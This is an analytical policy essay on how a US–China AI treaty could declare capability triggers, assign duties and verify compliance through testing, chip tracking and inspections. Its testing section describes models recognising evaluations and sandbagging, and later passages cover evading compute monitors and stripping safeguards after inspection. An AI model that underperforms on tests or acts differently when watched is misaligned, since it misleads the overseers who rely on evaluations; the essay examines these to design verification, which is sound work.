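Somebody must declare that a trigger has been met before any duty applies. For a compute threshold, this is mostly a matter of counting, and a serious incident usually leaves victims who can report it. The novice weapons tripwire is harder to judge because a person or body has to conclude from test results that a model has the capability, knowing that this conclusion may stop a country's leading AI project. An agreement has to settle who makes that judgment and how sure they must be.

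### What a test can prove

A model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can, and other experts can check the record and repeat the run. A failure shows only that the model didn't do the task with those prompts, those tools and that amount of computing power. Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. A failure on an easy test is still some evidence of safety if the testers tried hard to get the model to pass.

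Repeating a test helps, but it can still miss a task that a model completes only rarely. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times in a row. If its true success rate were 3 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so testers could be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a model with a success rate of 0.1 percent would fail all 100 runs about nine times in ten, and an attacker who could try 1,000 times with that model would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker would also have to recognise the success, which is easier with a software exploit than with a pathogen.

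These figures assume that a model performs as well in a test as in use, but the second *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly distinguish between the two. Models can recognize tests because the tasks are often tidier than real work and because published descriptions of tests can end up in training data. If training rewarded caution in settings that looked like tests, a model may have learned to be cautious mainly in those settings, without any plan to deceive. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a developer that wanted to stay below a trigger could train it to do so. Testers can make sandbagging harder by fine-tuning the model on the task or examining its inner workings, but both methods require much more access than an ordinary user has.

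### Proving danger or proving safety

Since some doubt will nearly always remain, many cases will depend on who bears the burden of proof, which the conditional AI safety treaty leaves unclear. The burden also affects what developers want from testing. If a developer may continue until someone proves danger, it benefits from weak tests and limited access. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to pay for good tests, and it already holds most of the relevant information. But because tests can't rule out a capability, strictly requiring proof of safety would make a conditional agreement close to a ban.

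Safety cases may eventually make the demand more realistic. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect developers to argue at first from evaluations showing that a system lacks some capability, and later from mathematical models or formal proofs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group GovAI have published a template for the first kind of argument, on offensive cyber capabilities. The template can't be used for a model that has the capability, because its developer would have to show that the safeguards work.

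A workable compromise would make the burden of proof depend on how much the duty demands of the developer. A strong score on a cheap test would be enough to require safeguards unless the developer rebutted it, while an order to halt would require a positive finding from a demanding test such as Karnofsky's limit eval. Governments would need to agree on the scores beforehand. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which France's evaluation institute gives similar advice, that evaluators should first establish which decision their work will inform and what results would change the next step.

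### Developers and national institutes as judges

Developers have the best access to their models, and some claim they can get better performance from them than outsiders can. They also have the most to lose from a finding that the trigger has been reached. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in November 2023 that governments shouldn't rely on companies to "mark their own homework", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Letting developers decide protects their secrets because nothing has to leave the company, but a rival government that disputes the finding can only object.

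Competing developers could test each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A competitor has the expertise and no wish to be lenient, but it would benefit from a finding that forced its rival to stop. Tests of public models would also come too late for a duty that applies before release.

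A national institute is a more credible judge if it has independence, money and access, and no institute in late 2026 clearly has all three. The US institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, says the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

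Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. But those ties would make its findings less persuasive abroad, because foreign governments would suspect that the White House had approved them. The centre's rules are also partly hidden. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it. The centre still does some of its work in public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on its draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its users.

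The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* gives $15 million for the centre and almost $90 million for AISI. By both estimates, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less on its public tester than Britain, which has no major developer.

Britain therefore has less commercial reason to protect the models it tests, but it depends on other countries for access to them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the administration said it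 wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, though AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

By October AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Washington can interrupt an ally's access with a request to two companies, a Chinese institute could hardly count on access without a binding right to it.

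China still has no central counterpart to CAISSI. Lee and Hedlin write that its government has wide powers over technology companies but divides oversight among several bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission. The Delo version of their article, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't compel a company to hand over its most advanced models. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing such models. Beijing could probably stop a model, but it has no obvious body whose technical finding another government would accept.

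### Networks and an international panel

Under mutual recognition, each institute would test the models made in its own country and the others would accept its results, so no foreign official would need to handle the weights. The tests would also stay secret. Secrecy matters even for tests unrelated to weapons, because developers can train models on any questions that leak. CAISSI's partner Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, built its DualChem test of 600 chemistry questions partly for this reason. Scale's policy chief argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need tests that models have never seen.

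But secrecy also makes a result hard to check. Canada's institute recommends publishing an evaluation's aims and methods while withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks, according to AISI. That is sensible for allies, but a rival may suspect that the withheld part contains the evidence it needs, especially if the published part indicates that the model has not reached the trigger.

Allied institutes have worked together since 2024. That autumn, the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, mainly on biology, cyber operations and software development. In November, the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed an international network. Its first joint exercise tested a Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, on tasks such as general knowledge and answering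 in several languages. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reports that minor differences in method could affect the results. Two institutes could therefore honestly disagree about a model.

The network ran two more exercises in 2025. One tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The other tested agents, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The published participant lists for both exercises include all ten members except the United States.

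In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full ability and make scores comparable. Common methods would remove some causes of disagreement. But the network, which does not include China, has a mission to share research and methods, and it doesn't oblige a member to act on another's finding.

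Britain and Canada have come closer to mutual recognition. In October 2026 they agreed to develop standards that would let each recognise the other's AI security practices, to explore coordinated evaluations and to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Great Britain*). They can do this because they already trust each other with secrets. Talks between Washington and Beijing are at a much earlier stage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They could compare methods without showing each other a model or promising to accept a result.

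An international panel could settle disputes that a network can't. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that the thresholds remain undefined. The power to convene governments also falls short of the power to declare that a trigger has been met.

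A panel would have only the access that states granted it, and its members might favour their own countries. It would also face the worst secrecy problem, since Chinese and American experts would together examine evidence about weapons and about each other's best models. A panel would be easier to accept if it only heard appeals. National institutes would run the tests, and the panel would examine their records when two of them disagreed. If the records didn't settle the matter, it would order a new test under agreed conditions.

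### A calculation with two institutes

The rule for combining findings can matter as much as the quality of the tests. Suppose two institutes independently test each model for a capability. Each institute detects the capability in 80 percent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of the models that lack it.

If either institute can declare the trigger met, a dangerous model goes undetected only when both miss it. Detection rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent, but false alarms rise to 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. If both must agree, detection falls to 0.8² = 64 percent and false alarms to 0.1² = 1 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, of which 100 have the capability, and adds a majority vote among three institutes of the same quality.

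| Rule | Detection | False alarms | Dangerous models caught, of 100 | Harmless models declared dangerous, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One institute decides | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 |
| Either of two can declare | 96% | 19% | 96 | 171 |
| Both of two must agree | 64% | 1% | 64 | 9 |
| Two of three must agree | 89.6% | 2.8% | 90 | 25 |

When either institute can declare, most declarations are wrong (171 out of 267) because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones in this example. When both must agree, only 9 out of 73 are wrong, but 36 dangerous models go ahead. Adding a third institute greatly improves the results. The difficulty for the United States and China would be finding one that both trusted and would give access to their models.

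Real institutes would not make independent mistakes. They use similar published methods, often see a model through access that its developer arranges, and may both be fooled by a model that recognises tests. Suppose one dangerous model in ten hides its capability from everybody, and each institute catches eight-ninths of the rest. Each would still detect 80 percent overall, but the chance that at least one of them detects a dangerous model would be 89 percent instead of 96, and the chance that both do would be 71 percent instead of 64. If their errors coincided completely, the second institute would add nothing, and both rules would give 80 and 10 percent. An agreement should therefore encourage institutes to use different methods for some of their tests, even though common methods make results easier to compare.

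The calculation also assumes that both institutes are honest. If the developer's home institute never declares a trigger met, a rule that needs both institutes to declare it will never take effect, while a rule that needs only one will depend on the rival state's institute. If the rival state's institute declares every model dangerous, a rule that needs only one will halt every model, and a rule that needs both will depend on the home institute. States could reasonably let either institute trigger extra safeguards and further testing, which are less disruptive if the alarm is false, but require both to agree, or a panel to rule, before a halt.

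### Three precedents

States have already tried giving the declaration to one official, to a vote among governments and to any aggrieved party.

The International Health Regulations of 2005 give the decision to a single official. Under Article 12, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) determines whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". He must consult the state where it is happening and consider the advice of an emergency committee, but neither can veto his decision. When the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus, its members disagreed. According to WHO's statement, several thought it too early to declare an emergency because of the category's "restrictive and binary nature". The committee met again on 30 January and agreed that the outbreak qualified, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus,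 declared the emergency that day. By then WHO had counted 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China.

The declaration created no binding duties. The director-general can issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. The committee did not recommend restrictions on travel or trade, yet the United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. States broadly accepted that there was an emergency but decided for themselves how to respond. They can tolerate one official having this power partly because a declaration obliges them to do so little, and they would probably want much more control over someone who could halt their AI projects. The committee's hesitation also supports having early-warning thresholds like those in the Venice statement, so that a judge can declare a warning while the evidence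 is still incomplete.

The European Union's deficit rule had a much clearer trigger. A protocol to its treaty set a reference value of 3 percent of gross domestic product for government deficits. But Article 104 of the treaty, as then numbered, left the Council of national ministers to decide whether a deficit was excessive, after an assessment by the European Commission. The Council declared Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and France's in June. That November the Commission recommended the next step towards possible fines. Each country was barred from voting on its own case but could vote on the other's. The recommendations failed to win the required majority, and the ministers adopted conclusions that put the procedures on hold.

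The Commission challenged those conclusions in court, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled them because the Council had departed from the treaty's procedure (case C-27/04). The Court did not make the ministers adopt the steps they had failed to approve. Neither country paid a fine, and governments loosened the rules in 2005. Both countries had accepted the deficit limit in principle but resisted its consequences when these became expensive. Governments could also manipulate the deficit figures, since they supplied their own. In 2004 Greece revised its deficit for the previous year from 1.7 to 4.6 percent of GDP.

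A 2011 regulation reversed the default for euro countries, so that a proposed sanction takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. This moved the political decision to an earlier stage, when the Commission decides what to recommend. In 2016 the Commission recommended cancelling fines for Spain and Portugal, and the Council agreed.

The UN Security Council had gone further in Resolution 2231 of 2015, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". Earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Under this arrangement, known as snapback, a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September,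 a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

The European Union and Britain put the sanctions on Iran back into effect. Iran, Russia and China rejected the snapback procedure as invalid, and in October they told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired. The United States had already tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members replied that it had no standing because it was no longer a participant, and almost no other country treated the sanctions as restored. An AI agreement that let one party's finding take effect automatically would have to state who may make the finding and whether a party in breach loses that right. Even then, a finding against an American or Chinese model would be harder to enforce than the sanctions on Iran. Other countries could apply those sanctions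 when China and Russia refused, but the government that rejected a finding about a model might be the only one able to stop the work.

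## What states would have to do, and how others could check

After someone declares that a model has met the trigger, a government has to act, and its rival has to be able to check that it did. Some possible duties would burden a state far more than others, and some of the lighter ones are among the hardest to check.

### Seven duties, from cheapest to costliest

Convening negotiations requires very little from a government. It can send diplomats to a meeting without a new law, and its rival will know whether they came. A meeting doesn't make any model safer, but it is a reasonable first response to ambiguous evidence.

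A government that must notify other parties when a model meets the trigger needs a law requiring developers to report to it by a deadline, and a standing order requiring its defence ministry and intelligence services to do the same. A rival learns from each notice how far ahead or behind it is, which could speed up the race that both sides want to slow. If no notice comes, the rival can't tell whether no model has met the trigger, nobody has tested one, or somebody has hidden the result.

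To share test results, a state would need the power to compel tests and to pass companies' secrets to other governments. American officials would need explicit permission, because federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A rival state that received the results still wouldn't know how hard the testers had tried to find out what the model could do.

To check another state's model, a state would have to test the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a British pilot that suggests how. AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, to run safety tests using Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties combine secret data and see only the agreed result. This lets the developer keep its weights secret from the tester, who can also keep the test questions secret.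 But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current versions of the feature.

Protecting model weights is in each state's own interest, since no government wants a rival or a terrorist group to steal its companies' best models. Each government needs to set a security standard, inspect companies against it and apply it to its own laboratories. Proving this to a rival is difficult, because a full account of a company's defences would also show how to get past them, and foreign inspectors might report to the intelligence service planning the theft. A rival can be sure that security has failed only when stolen weights turn up. States could accept an auditor's certificate instead, because a government that neglects security also harms itself.

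Restricting deployment costs companies revenue and deprives users of a useful model. To enforce restrictions, a government needs the power to block a release and to set conditions on who may use the model and for what. Anyone with an account can test whether a public model gives dangerous advice, so this duty is among the easier ones to check. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve customers in China, so Chinese testers would need accounts guaranteed by the agreement. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them safer answers. Tests of public products also miss models that a company or ministry runs privately.

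A ban on open release is the easiest of the burdensome duties to check, because published weights are visible to everyone. But a breach cannot be undone, since people will have copied the files. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of leading models, while the main American companies mostly sell access to theirs. A ban would therefore take away one of China's ways of winning users abroad, and the United States would give up much less. Researchers and small companies in other countries would also lose models they can run themselves, although they might have no part in the talks.

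An American ban could also face a constitutional challenge, because courts have treated source code as protected speech and have not settled whether model weights are protected too. When the Biden administration introduced export controls on weights in January 2025, it exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule.

Pausing training is the most demanding duty. The government must be able to order a company to stop, verify that it has, and halt its own projects too. The value of a pause depends heavily on what others do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would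 probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are rough and come from a paper that advocates a global halt. Pausing work on one dangerous model could still prevent harm from that model, but a government that expects a rival to build an equivalent within months has little reason to order a pause.

A rival can't easily see a pause from outside, because a data centre that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers. Research can also continue without large clusters, so checking limits on it would mean monitoring people as well as machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check such limits, especially at organisations with the expertise and resources of OpenAI or Anthropic.

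| Duty | Cost to the state | Needed at home | What a rival could observe | How well others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene negotiations | Very low | Diplomats | Who attends | Very well |
| Notify other parties | Low, but reveals who is ahead | Reporting law; orders to ministries | Notices sent, but not those withheld | Poorly without other evidence |
| Share test results | Low to moderate | Power to compel tests and disclose secrets | Scores, but not the effort behind them | Fairly, if the rival can repeat the tests |
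| Protect weights | Moderate, and mostly worth paying anyway | Security standard and inspectors | Certificates and public failures | Poorly |
| Restrict deployment | Moderate to high | Power over releases and users | How public products behave | Well for public use, poorly for private use |
| Forbid open release | Low for some states, high for others | Power to prohibit publication | Published weights | Very well |
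| Pause training | Very high | Power to stop companies; control of military projects | Activity at known data centres, with access | Fairly with inspectors, poorly without |

For the novice weapons tripwire, restricting deployment and forbidding open release offer the most benefit for the burden they impose. Both directly limit a terrorist's access, and outsiders can largely check whether each is being followed. States should require a pause only when a developer can't make its safeguards work.

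Every duty except convening is harder to check when a project is military. A president or party leadership can usually give orders to a defence ministry without new legislation, but a rival has no accounts to test and no public product to examine. The 1991 strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (START) shows that adversaries can open military sites to each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls it perhaps the closest precedent, because it combined detailed technical requirements with ways of checking them. But its inspectors counted missiles and launchers, which, unlike AI models, cannot be copied from one computer to another.

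### Checking, step by step

Each state first lists its large data centres and describes what they are being used for. Its rival then has to find out whether the list is complete and the descriptions are true.

Inspectors would naturally start with chip and customs records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. Older chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.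 Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Customs data can reveal suspicious routes. Researchers have also proposed having each chip answer signals from servers at known locations. The delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and rates it as achievable in the near term.

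Cloud providers could also supply evidence. They already record who rents their chips, for how long, and how much power the work uses. When customers cooperate, software can recognise AI training from such records with about 95 percent accuracy. A customer can evade the reports by splitting work between providers. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, an older language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could have been trained in 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Cloud reports also would not cover a company or army that uses its own data centre.

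Satellite images and electricity records can help states find data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Their cooling equipment looks out of place on buildings of that size. Smaller facilities are harder to spot, since the cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records are also limited, because factories and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads too. If a state actively hides a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think other states can rule out its existence, even if it has 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

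A facility too small for satellites to identify could still breach a compute threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues would prohibit all training above that level. The same facility would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A low threshold therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller facilities than a high one does.

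For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. This is sound advice for chips not yet made, but it would help less with chips that are already missing, or with a country that learned to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

At known sites, inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register and check how the machines are connected. Ansari rates such visits as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Baker and colleagues would add interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. None of these methods lets an inspector see what a chip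 is calculating.

Hardware mechanisms are meant to fill that gap, and some recent results are promising. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single AI chip. He recorded the current during permitted work, then used software to flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

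The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, which inspectors must make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training (90 seconds) to the 340 samples (about half an hour) that set the alarm level, the system stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. The monitor gave no sign that it had failed, and a routine check with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson also used one chip and a small model, whereas a leading developer trains across many thousands of chips.

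Other designs are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a coded fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. Meters built into chips could count operations directly, but Ansari found no working prototype. He cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, meters would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

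| Method | What it can establish | Ready in late 2026? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and customs records | Who bought most chips | Trade data yes; a full register soon | Smuggling and chips already missing |
| Cloud provider reports | Who rents computing, and how much | Yes, if providers cooperate | Private and military data centres |
| Satellites and energy records | Where large facilities are | Yes, above about 10 megawatts | Small or hidden sites |
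| Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Whether equipment and staff accounts match declarations | Yes, if the host allows access | What the chips are calculating |
| Power sensors and network recorders | Whether chips are doing the declared work | No; early tests and designs | Tampering and large clusters |
| Meters and security features on chips | How much computing took place, and which program ran | No; years away for treaty use | Physical attacks and older chips |

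### Why computing is easier to check than capability

All these methods track equipment or its use. Chips are physical objects that draw power, and a training run uses many of them for weeks. A capability, however, belongs to a model, which is a file, and testers can discover it only by using the model. Even with perfect records showing that a run had used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a given set of data, inspectors would still have to test the finished model to learn whether it could guide a novice through making a weapon.

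Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that a developer trained and used its models as declared from checking that those models have the required properties. Better records help with the second task by ensuring that testers receive the right model, but they can't make up for a weak test. Even a perfect test also can't cover models that nobody has declared.

Safeguards are even harder to check, because within days of passing an inspection a developer can change a filter or fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for the original training. If a monitoring system has a 2 percent margin of error, a 10²⁵ FLOP run leaves 2 × 10²³ FLOP unaccounted for, more than twice what such fine-tuning would typically need.

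The novice tripwire is the clearest example of the problem, because monitoring designed for thousands of chips running for months could easily miss a small system used by one terrorist. Compute records can help select models for testing and show that a halted run has stopped. To check safeguards, states need repeated tests of the model actually in use. A fingerprint of the weights taken during a test could help inspectors confirm that the developer has not swapped the model, but they would need trusted hardware to compare that fingerprint with the running model's. They would have to check the filters separately, because filters are not part of the weights.

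### Powers that governments already have

The European Union comes closest to having the powers needed for the middle of the list. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, demand access for its own evaluations and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act also allows officials to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements.

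But it largely excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Ansari, the European, American and British approaches have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

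American state laws give governments more information about AI developers than control over them. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that cover the security of unreleased model weights. Those developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. These laws would help a government send timely notices, but they don't give it a general power to halt training. The Constitution also forbids US states to make treaties, and they can't regulate the Pentagon's projects.

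Federal law on this subject is weaker than either state's. President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order in January 2025. A draft bill from June 2026 would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill would also give the Commerce Department's testing centre $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget.

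The draft was later divided into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require risk plans, incident reports and independent review, and would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September it was still waiting for a committee hearing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear what form any AI legislation will take. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, the duties Saxena describes would not give the US government the power to stop training on the basis of another government's finding.

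China has less difficulty with legal authority because it already requires companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. But those rules cover services offered to the public, so a foreign government would learn little from them about unreleased models or the military's work.

### The novice commitment as a clause between two states

The clause below adapts the Carnegie Endowment paper's example for a treaty. It covers only biological weapons, because researchers have developed the most relevant tests for them. Its numbers are illustrative, and technical annexes would contain the tests and standards.

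1. *Trigger.* Each party ensures that every covered model takes the agreed computer-based tests, with its safeguards switched off, at least every three months during development and before release. Covered models are those above an agreed compute threshold and specialised biological models on an agreed list. A model meets the trigger when it reaches the pass mark.
2. *Notice period.* The party responsible for the model notifies the other within 72 hours. It supplies the score, a fingerprint of the weights and a description of the safeguards it will use.
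3. *Duties.* From the time the model meets the trigger, the party ensures that nobody publishes the weights and that whoever holds them meets the agreed security standard. Only approved staff may use the model until testers from both parties have spent 30 days trying to get weapons advice from it and have stayed below an agreed success rate. If the model also passes a demanding laboratory test and the safeguards are still inadequate after 60 days, the party halts its training until they are adequate. These duties apply equally to companies and government agencies.
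4. *Evidence.* The other party may repeat the computer-based tests inside the developer's country, on equipment that both have examined, and take away only the scores. It receives accounts for testing the released model. An auditor accepted by both certifies the security of the weights without revealing the defences. During a halt, inspectors may visit the data centre and read its power and network records.
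5. *Remedy.* A party that suspects a breach may ask for an explanation within seven days and then demand an inspection. If the breach continues, it may restrict sales of chips and computing services to the other party and suspend its own duty to halt training. It may not suspend the other safeguards.

Either party's institute could declare the trigger met for the safeguards, while a halt would need both institutes or the appeals panel.

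These remedies differ from the usual response in arms control, where one side's breach often frees the other to do the same. If one country let terrorists use a dangerous model, the other would gain nothing by releasing its own. The remedies start small because evidence of a breach will often be unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar progression, from requests for clarification to closer inspection, and then to temporary pauses and partial penalties.

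| Company term | In the clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A "substantial chance" of success for a malicious novice | Changed to a pass mark on named tests | Each government could interpret "substantial" to suit itself |
| A "catastrophically damaging" weapon | Dropped; the tests define the danger | The parties would otherwise have to agree on likely deaths or losses |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Narrowed to biological weapons | The other kinds need tests of their own |
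| Testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, from Anthropic's policy | Changed to every three months | A rival can check a date more easily than an estimate of better algorithms |
| A determined user would "reliably fail" to get advice | Changed to a maximum success rate in joint testing | The developer can't be the only judge |
| Terrorists would be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights | Changed to a certified standard | A likelihood is hard to inspect |
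| Not even storing a model without adequate safeguards | Dropped; secure storage and a halt replace it | Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone |
| Pausing when the developer sees warning signs | Changed to a test result and a 60-day deadline | A rival needs to know when the duty begins |
| Open release left undecided | Added as a prohibition above the trigger | Published weights defeat the other safeguards |
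| The developer's freedom to amend its policy | Dropped; changes need both parties' consent | Neither state could otherwise rely on the promise |
| No mention of government projects | Added | A state could otherwise move the model to a ministry |

The two governments could agree on the tests, exchange notices and provide accounts for checking public models before any new hardware is ready. Repeating tests on an unreleased model is harder, because neither side would trust the other's computers with its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, though someone would still have to build them and test whether a hostile state could break in. The US government would also need a new statute, or an emergency power that courts would uphold, before it could promise to halt a company's training run.

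## Rivals outside the agreement, escape clauses and exit

Even a government with the legal power to halt a training run would hesitate to use it if a rival outside the agreement could carry on. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper suggested an escape clause for companies in that position, which would let a developer stop keeping its commitments if someone who isn't keeping them is close to building more capable models. In 2024 he hoped nobody would need the clause soon, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had shown interest in such commitments.

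He also quotes a more demanding version by METR. It lets a developer continue only if it has strong reason to think that others are going ahead with "comparably dangerous" models and has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. If it continues, it must seek the US government's views, work with the authorities on immediate limits for every developer, including itself, and tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. Anthropic's 2026 policy makes the exception far wider than METR did, because it no longer promises a pause unless the company has a significant lead.

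### The clause between states

METR's version of the escape clause relies on a government that can stop all developers. States have no such authority above them, since the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. A state that used the clause could consult the other parties and explain its decision, but nobody could impose a limit on all sides.

A state could use the escape clause more often if its closest rivals had not signed the agreement. Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. If China did not sign, an American president could claim at almost any time that a rival was close. If both countries signed, that claim would be harder to make because the remaining competitors would be much further behind.

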